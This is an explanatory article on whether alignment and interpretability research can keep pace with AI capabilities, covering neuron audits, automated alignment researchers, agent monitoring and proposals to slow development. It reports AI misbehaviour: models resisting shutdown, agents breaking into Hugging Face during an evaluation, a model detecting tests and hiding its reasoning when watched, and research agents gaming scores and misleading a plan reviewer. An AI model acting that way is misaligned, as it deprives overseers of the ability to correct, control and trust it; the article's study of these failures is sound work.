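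Cammarata's figures come from two language models. The Hindustan Times reports the figures for GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and called them "poles".

| Model | What Cammarata counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | Neurons he could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
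| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

In Qwen3-32B, about another 7% of the poles had two related functions, and Cammarata didn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* warns against calling this a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since the two figures come from different models and count different things. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is better because the model stayed the same, but Cammarata had much better AI tools in 2026, and "one main meaning" may be an easier standard than the one he used in 2023. The definition matters much more than sampling error, which would usually move the 70% figure by no more than about four points with a sample of 500.

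Nanda thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, because describing it as a V-shape neuron or as a neuron for several V-shaped things would predict much the same responses.

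His other doubt, which is harder to settle with definitions, is that people may understand each neuron without understanding what the neurons do together. He imagines a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but nobody could check every combination of neurons one by one. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons.

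Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on, like a jigsaw puzzle, because each neuron understood limits what its neighbours could be doing. He thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for a broad concept such as deception, which could have many parts that matter for safety. This is possible, but the essay provides much more evidence about individual neurons than about whether the pieces fit together. He calls his argument a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary, and he has promised a technical paper. Nanda found the work interesting but not "a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

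If Cammarata is right, the benefits could be large. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines people weakening the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception and continuously monitoring its internal activity while it works. It also stresses that the field is far from this. Chris Olah, who started much of the research, has said that much of what happens in neural networks may turn out to be unobservable.

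### Working out motives afterwards

For now, researchers often investigate a model's motives only after it has done something strange. Nanda calls this "model forensics". Researchers propose possible reasons for the behaviour and look for evidence that distinguishes between them, sometimes without looking inside the model. For example, his team has studied why models resist being shut down by finding the smallest change to the instructions that stops the resistance.

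METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of a much more serious case on 26 August 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

The difference matters for preventing a repeat. If the agents wanted the answers, developers could try hiding them better. If the agents wanted to know how the scoring worked, they might break in somewhere else even when there were no answers to steal. METR's explanation could be tested by telling similar agents exactly how the scoring works and seeing whether they lose interest in finding out by other means. If it correctly predicted the result, it would be much more convincing than an explanation that only fits what already happened.

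METR reached its conclusion about six weeks after the break-in, soon enough to help with the next model. Researchers probably also learn something from it about how training produces such motives. But people can investigate a failure afterward only if it leaves them able to do so.

### Two speeds without a common unit

AI capabilities, the other side of Amodei's race, are easier to measure, though still difficult. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected a problem that had inflated recent values by up to about a quarter. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security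 Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

By May 2026 METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks aren't long enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. It found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The measures of capability have problems too, but they all show fast progress.

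Comparing the growth of interpretability with the growth of AI capabilities doesn't show who is winning the race. In roughly three years, the share of GPT-2 XL's neurons with a known meaning rose about 41-fold, if we accept Cammarata's figures, while METR's time horizon rose at least 270-fold over about the same period. But the share of neurons can't go above 100%, whereas a time horizon has no limit. Someone could also understand every neuron and still not know a model's motivations.

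Counting features or recovered concepts has the same problem, because nobody knows how many of them it takes to identify a motivation. The task also changes as models improve. Explaining how a model finds the capital of Texas is different from explaining why it chose one plan over another during 16 hours of work. Better AI can also help explain models, since AI tools already label neurons and features, so the speed of AI progress and the speed of progress in understanding it aren't independent.

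Repeated auditing games might measure whether interpretability is keeping up with new models. Every six months, one team could plant a varied set of goals in the newest models, and other teams could have the same number of days to find them. If they found 16 out of 20 in the first round and 12 out of 20 two years later, interpretability would have fallen behind on that task, even if researchers had named many new features. If they found 19 instead, it would be catching up, at least with planted goals.

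Without something like this, it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met its 2027 target of detecting "most model problems", because nobody has a count of all the problems in any frontier model.

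## 2023 to 2026: AI systems that do both kinds of research

Interpretability researchers already use AI to label neurons and features. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a much more ambitious plan. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI far more intelligent than people. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it to do most of the work.

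Under this plan, people need to understand only one system, of roughly human ability, well enough to trust its research. The team intended to use AI to help people judge answers that were hard to check, and to search the automated researcher's behaviour and internal activity for problems. It also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. If the company's total grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke it up. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He moved to Anthropic and continued working on automated alignment research.

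### Which research speeds up first

An AI that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too, so automation could speed up both sides of the race. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two futures. In one, AI makes capability research ten times as fast in 2030 but doesn't do the same for alignment research until 2032. In the other, alignment research speeds up first.

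A hypothetical example shows how much those two years could matter. Suppose that, at today's pace, building AGI would take ten more years of research and understanding it would take twelve, and that each kind of research becomes ten times as fast once AI can automate it.

| When AI speeds up the research | Years until AGI | Years until understanding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 12 | −2 |
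| Both sides after 3 years | 3.7 | 3.9 | −0.2 |
| Capability after 3 years, safety after 5 | 3.7 | 5.7 | −2 |
| Safety after 3 years, capability after 5 | 5.5 | 3.9 | +1.6 |

If both kinds of research speed up tenfold, the same one still finishes first, but a two-year gap between them shrinks to about ten weeks. A short pause could cover that gap, though governments would have much less time to arrange one. If only one kind speeds up tenfold, twenty years of that work would take two.

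The post predicts that capability research will mostly speed up first. Its author scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors, combining his own judgement with ratings from AI models. A higher score means that AI should speed up the area more easily. These are the averages:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether the work succeeded | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
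| Not held back by a shortage of computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Needs engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk that the AI sabotages it | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.2** | **6.4** |

The prediction depends most on feedback. Researchers who want a more capable model can train one and see whether it improved on a benchmark, but those working on alignment theory may not know for years whether an idea was any good. Alignment theory got the lowest score of the ten areas.

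The result depends heavily on the weights. Capability research benefits from clear feedback, but its need for computing power almost cancels out that advantage. Doubling the weight on computing power would cut the gap between the two sides from 1.2 points to about 0.1. The author spent roughly a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly, which seems right.

A commenter thought that long tasks would slow capability research more than safety research. Once an AI can do most jobs that take a week, testing whether the next version is better takes a long time, unless somebody finds a quick substitute for the full test. Safety researchers have always needed substitutes, because nobody can give an AI enough power to take over and then watch what it does. Many of their substitutes are quick, so AI that can only handle short tasks could still help them. But a quick test can be misleading,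 as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly because it recognised the tests.

The commenter also thought there was a good chance that AI wouldn't try to sabotage safety research, in which case the two sides might speed up about equally. The author replied that leaving out this factor wouldn't change the conclusion, because it only reduces the gap to 0.9. Ben West, another commenter, pointed out that some research benefits from quantity even if the quality is mediocre. For example, people who study how to catch an AI inserting a backdoor into software could use lots of crude examples.

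Companies could change the order deliberately. The post suggests that they use each new model only for safety research for its first month, which at ten times the usual speed would be worth ten months of work. It also wants safety researchers to turn more of their problems into measurable scores and build tools for automating their own work, though it admits that the tools could have spillover. (Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* would go further and restrict the training of AI that can automate AI research.)

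### When safety costs the most

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about risks from AI, asked in 2024 how the "safety tax" would change as progress speeds up. The safety tax is the extra investment in safety that developers need to make to avoid a catastrophe. He thinks it is fairly low for early AGI, because a system about as intelligent as people would struggle to gain enough power to threaten humanity. He thinks it is also low for very advanced superintelligence, because by then people and AI will have had a lot of practice aligning powerful systems.

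The peak comes in between, with AI that is mildly to moderately superintelligent. By then, AI may do some kinds of research far better than people but still be poor at others. If it gets good at capability research before safety research, which Cotton-Barratt considers likely because capability is easier to measure, the amount of safety work needed could rise just when safety researchers are least able to keep up. Earlier AI could make this period easier by helping companies and countries agree to slow down. Cotton-Barratt says he would rather be wrong than vague, and he isn't very confident in any of this.

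He also expects AI to become good at questions that have factual answers but that nobody can test directly, such as whether a new system would do something terrible. Developers could train this skill on similar questions whose answers they already know. One commenter was more doubtful, because AI had improved most in subjects with clear right and wrong answers. The forecast describes the same feedback problem, and if AI doesn't overcome it, the safety tax might not come down again.

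### What automated safety researchers did in 2026

By 2026 people could test some of these predictions. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Leike co-wrote, AI agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Researchers measure how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong one this training recovers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents recovered 97% of the gap and human researchers recovered 23%.

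Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, and set five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each. The agents read a survey of earlier research, then each one repeated the same steps for up to 48 hours:

1. Choose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results.
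2. Submit the code to another copy of Claude, which rejects it if it breaks the rules.
3. Train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. Get a score from a separate program and share it with the other agents.

The score comes from three to five public benchmarks. For each one, the program calculates

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

and combines the results using a geometric mean. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another, it gets 40%. If it makes no progress on one of them, it gets zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving a single test. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly make the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

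The agents found methods that worked for all ten problems. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also helped on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Anthropic compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the human proposals on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six researchers. These averages overstate the agents' lead, because the best human proposal was much better than the average one, and Claude's best method beat it by only 20%.

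Neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues treat this as a direct comparison. Each human researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't improve it after seeing its score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Giving people as many attempts would be fairer but expensive. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 at the study's rate of $4 an hour, not counting the chips, while five people at $150 an hour would cost $36,000, which is itself a reason to use agents for this kind of work.

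Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help either. They did about equally well in 30 runs with one and 30 runs without. On problems like these, testing many ideas quickly seems to matter more than starting with a good one.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to what the Superalignment team had in mind, but Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the audit score, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

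The agents could only fix problems that people already knew how to measure. A model may stop deceiving people on a benchmark because it has become more honest or because it has learned what such tests look like, and the study doesn't establish which. In the Opus experiment, Chen and colleagues did reject methods that made the model more aware of being tested. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

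Chen and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. The forecast's author thinks AI is better at engineering than at coming up with new insights, which is another reason for doubt. Capability research also needs some insight, so this weakness may slow both kinds of research.

### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the estimate uses a scale from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

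Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to rate the work. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figures, though the company plans to let independent evaluators check important measures.

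If AI leads a quarter of the work, research doesn't necessarily go a quarter faster, since people may spend the time they save on checking. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. By contrast, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from benchmark scores that Anthropic made more than half a year's normal progress in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview. But one unusually good model is weak evidence of a lasting change, since it could also come from a large increase in computing power.

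In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticises an earlier attempt by Anthropic to judge automation by surveying its staff, because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thinks Anthropic overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

For the race, the split between safety and capability research matters more than the total. During one week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12% of the computing power used for research driven by AI. The higher share is some evidence against the forecast that capability research will speed up first, though capability research still received about seven times as much of the AI-driven computing. Anthropic warns that this is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time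 without using much computing power.

### Checking research that an AI did

If nobody understands what motivates an AI, nobody can be sure that it is doing safety research honestly. People therefore have to check its research, but they wanted an AI to do the research because they couldn't do enough of it themselves.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in their study, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and monitored it, and it caught the agents partly because they wrote about cheating in their reasoning, which a later model might not do.

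In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could go badly wrong even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps establish whether the next one is safe. Even if ten such judgements each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be only about 60%.

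They worry most about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard for a good answer and on which people's judgement is unreliable. One example is deciding how far the results of an honesty test on a weak model apply to a much stronger one. Later experiments corrected nineteenth-century physicists' belief that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but an AI developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

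Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. If developers train it to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Some of its errors will also be unlike a person's. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could allow the model being tested to detect the test.

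Copies of the same AI are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that three tests each miss 20% of the dangerous models but never flag a safe one. If the tests fail independently, a model that passes all three has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If they all miss the same models, the chance is about 2.2%, more than twenty times as high. Someone who treats the tests as independent could therefore badly underestimate the risk, even if they get every individual result right.

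Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. Developers could train an AI on research that people can check and rely on it to be equally careful with research they can't check. To do this safely, they would have to predict how the training will carry over, which nobody understands well. Or they could make the difficult research easier to check, for instance by breaking it into smaller pieces or by having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This may not eliminate shared blind spots, because somebody still has to put the pieces together.

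Chen and colleagues kept to problems where benchmarks can show whether a method works, partly because these problems are safer to automate. They suggest training agents to reveal more of their reasoning, and training a model to predict which new kinds of misbehaviour will appear in the next generation. These are sensible precautions, but somebody would have to check the model that makes the predictions.

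Checking also limits how much automation can speed things up. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's staff now spend so much effort reviewing Claude's code that review has become the bottleneck. If people have to do a share h of the work themselves and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times as fast. Suppose AI makes everything except human checking ten times as fast. If checking is 5% of capability research, that research becomes about 6.9 times as fast. If it is 30% of safety research, that becomes only about 2.7 times as fast. Safety researchers could catch up by checking less, but they would then be relying on an AI they don't yet understand.

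Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. People can't read everything that so many agents do, so this may be a reasonable way to use their time, but it works only if the automatic systems pass on the records that most need human review.

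### Measuring which side is gaining

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of automation and its effects. Three of them could compare safety research with capability research directly:

- Test AI on tasks from both kinds of research and see where it improves faster.
- Give the same tasks to people, to AI and to teams of both, and compare the results.
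- Ask safety staff and capability staff how much AI speeds up their work.

Surveys are the cheapest of these, but METR's criticism applies to them. Tests of AI alone are also fairly easy to run, though most existing ones cover software engineering, which both kinds of research need. Experiments with people and AI would probably be the most informative because they could measure how much AI speeds up the work, but skilled researchers are expensive and their skills vary.

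Chan and colleagues also want to measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. A company could record how often AI-written code and analyses turn out to be faulty under different levels of human review. It could also plant sabotage and measure how much of it the monitors catch. If AI were making more of the important decisions while its work contained more undetected faults, the company would have good reason to slow down.

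Anthropic's 26% covers all of its AI research, so it can't show whether safety or capability research is further along. Repeated auditing games could help if AI auditors competed against human auditors. If the AI auditors found more of the planted goals in each new generation of models, automation would be helping with at least part of understanding those models.

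## 2023 to 2026: Slowing capability research to give understanding time

People who doubt that safety research can go fast enough, even with AI doing much of it, can try to slow capability research instead, aiming to make C later in the notation of the margin. In March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies carried on, but by September 2026 the head of one of them was asking the whole industry to slow down.

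### MIRI stops expecting to finish in time

In January 2024 MIRI said alignment research was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In a later newsletter, it said it instead wanted governments to agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time, until the world found some realistic way forward. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

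One reader's comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* summarizes the reasoning by saying that if people can't speed up alignment work, they have to slow down capability work. MIRI didn't claim to be confident that slowing capability work was possible, but it had become more pessimistic about alignment and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful about international agreements. It also continued to support some alignment research.

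*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a forum post by somebody who had found the strategy baffling, tries to work out why other researchers don't share the MIRI leaders' pessimism. It puts the leaders' estimate of the chance of disaster above 90%. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and others who have thought about the arguments for just as long are much less pessimistic. The post takes this disagreement as a sign that the field doesn't yet understand the problem well.

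It traces part of the disagreement to how much people allow for human error. An optimist may imagine a good team building a safe aircraft on its first attempt, while a pessimist expects the team to argue, cut corners and discover some problems too late to fix them. People also disagree about what the first AGI has to do. If it only has to follow instructions, people can correct it as it improves and use its help to align the next version. A commenter objected that an AI able to give that kind of help would already be about as creative as humanity, and that whatever produced it might soon produce something much smarter.

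The optimistic plan therefore needs AI to improve slowly enough for people to stop and adjust it, so even optimists have a reason to want slower progress. The post suggests that both camps might settle on working hard on alignment while slowing AI down as much as they can. A complete stop isn't realistic, according to the post, because people are very unlikely to give up the rewards of AGI.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

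Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposals to slow down "made little sense", because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability and they spent that time on alignment.

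Two developments changed his mind about pacing. AI had begun to help build its successors, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps:

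1. Companies let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has already promised to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Governments would have to support some of these agreements, which could otherwise run into legal trouble.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everybody complies.

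The first step helps with the second, because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and more reliable day-to-day operations. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so it couldn't overtake the United States in the meantime.

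Pacing in this sense is much milder than what MIRI wants. Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast". In November, he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, but he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

His criticism of the 2023 proposals seems fair when applied to experiments, since six months with GPT-4 would have taught researchers little about how groups of agents behave. But some useful work, such as lawmaking, didn't need better models. Amodei complained in 2026 that laws pass slowly while AI advances very quickly, and lawmakers could have used an earlier pause to get started.

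Alberto Romero reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, xAI's Elon Musk, though a supporter, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse, but it wouldn't prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a company's own evaluation.

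OpenAI had already tried a brief pause. After finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, the company held back its biggest training run for a few weeks in August 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests (80,000 Hours, 2026). Around half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it was told that somebody was reading it. The pause was long enough to find this problem but too short to solve it, and OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

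### Danger per month and danger per advance

Slowing down can also add to the danger. In 2014 Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability in the world, and it builds up with every month the system exists. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system with unknown properties, so it depends on how far AI advances, not how long that takes.

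If developers take twice as long over the same advances, the total step hazard stays the same but the total state hazard rises. The extra time is useful only if people learn enough during it to make up for the longer exposure.

Here is a made-up example. A company needs ten advances to get to AGI. Each advance adds 0.02 to the total hazard, and each month along the way adds 0.01. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of

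1 − e^(−H)

With one advance a month, H is 0.3 and the probability is 26%. With one advance every two months, H is 0.4 and the probability is 33%. But suppose safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining hazard every month:

| Hazard removed each month | One advance a month | One advance every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 33% |
| 10% | 18% | 16% |
| 20% | 13% | 10% |

So whether to slow down depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

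### Whether a year would be enough

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard at any moment is

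[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is how capable AI has become, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained early goes on protecting every later model. Each time S grows by about 0.69, the hazard halves.

The regulator makes two promises. The hazard will never go above a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, which would mean a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in a month spent at the ceiling. And no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, since a foreign rival might otherwise take the lead. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, so the regulator has 30 months at most. Gan then works out whether that is long enough:

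1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing it by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months. All of them take at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30.
4. If research is only a fraction *a* as productive, they take 17.2/*a* months. That fits within 30 months only if *a* is at least 0.57.

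The regulator can't keep both promises under any rule if the value is below 0.57. A value above 0.57 isn't enough on its own, because a laboratory that gives all its computing power to safety research never builds the next model.

Gan therefore tests a policy he calls "learn-then-replay". The laboratory does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after the delay the planned capability research takes an eighth of the laboratory's computing power instead of half. The laboratory gives the rest to safety research, and customers get none until the period is over. Under this policy, the laboratory keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. In a shorter version, the laboratory spends 7.5 months on safety research and then leaves some computing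 power for customers.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Value of customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then replay | 0.69 of the assumed value | 8% | 13% |
| A year of safety research, then replay | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Cheaper version | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The paper's headline comparison of 75% with 8% uses a different value for the productivity of safety research in each figure. With the same value for both, the figure falls from 75% to 2%.

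### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, based the 18 months, the 75% and the year of allowable delay on judgement, not measurement. It also used judgement to estimate that the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk.

Gan infers the productivity of safety research from that last estimate. He treats the regulation as a one-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual level, and calculates how much researchers would have to learn for the risk to fall to 40%. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. If each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a year of it leaves about 36% of the hazard, or 0.493. The year of waiting adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a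 40% chance of catastrophe.

Gan's assumed value therefore comes from somebody's guess that slowing down would work fairly well, so the model can't provide independent evidence that it would. The model does calculate what follows from the guess, including how wrong the guess can be before the promises fail.

The 75% is also higher than many other estimates. Gan mentions forecasters who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower figure doesn't change the 0.57 in his calculation, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. A laboratory that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would still have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. The replay policies do much better because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

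The model also shows why people who agree about the danger can want such different delays. A laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling needs a year of delay if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Somebody as optimistic as Amodei about research on current models can be satisfied with a year or two, while MIRI expects much less from the research and so wants a much longer delay.

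Slowing down could be harmful if safety research achieved nothing. Gan tests a rule that cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 7.7%. In this case, the rule delays the end of the period by a year and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later spends less time in the most dangerous stages. But this result assumes that an advance made twice as fast is no more dangerous in total. The benefit could disappear if a sudden rush of progress is especially dangerous, as many critics of pauses fear.

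### When to use the extra time

Amodei's comparison with bacteria is really an argument about timing, since he thinks a month of research is worth more with better models. Gan's model can weigh this against the cost of waiting. A short pause saves roughly

mA − w

of total hazard per month, where A is the hazard still to come, m is the share of it that a month of research removes, and w is the monthly hazard of the model that already exists. At the start of Gan's scenario, with safety research at its usual level, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value then falls, because the existing model gets more dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good.

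But better models could make research more productive, and lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan looks at both effects for a one-year pause in which safety research gets the computing power that capability research was using. If research becomes three times as productive over the period but early lessons stay valid, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If early lessons also lose half their value by the end, the best time is month 9.2.

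In that last case, pausing at month 9.2 reduces the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, and pausing immediately reduces it by 44.8. So even when the assumptions favour waiting, pausing too early costs only about three points. Waiting too long could cost far more, since three quarters of the hazard in the full-speed scenario comes in the last three months. People who don't know exactly how close they are to dangerous AI should therefore probably err on the early side. (This says little about 2023, because Gan's scenario starts with AI that can already automate software engineering.)

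### Why safety research needs time with each model

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reaches a similar conclusion without estimating probabilities. It uses a simple picture from Carlsmith, in which a company has a "capability frontier", the most capable AI it has built or deployed, and a "safety range", the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. Safety research extends the range. The company uses evaluations to estimate whether the frontier is about to move outside the range, and if it is, the company has to be able to stop advancing the frontier.

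Much safety research is useful only if the company building a model can stop. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for hidden goals and forecast what the next models will do. If a company can't delay because a rival is close behind, it gains little from learning that its new model is dangerous. The release of Astra despite the testers' doubts is a fairly good example.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it makes AI development twice as fast, each model is the most advanced for only half as long. Researchers then learn less at each level of capability, so they know less by the time AI becomes dangerous. Competition also tempts companies to move people and AI agents from safety to capability research.

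Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the reply that slowing frontier progress would also slow the safety research that depends on it. Newer models are better to study, which was Anthropic's reason for building them, and they can do some of the research.

Both sides could be right, depending on how often new models arrive. Suppose researchers can learn ten useful things from each generation of models, and they learn one a month. If a new generation arrives every five months, they learn only half of what they could from each. If one arrives every ten months, they learn everything. If one arrives every twenty months, they spend half their time waiting for something new to study. Amodei's description of an "almost endless gold mine" suggests that researchers are still far from running out of things to learn, and his company has more access to these models than almost anybody else.

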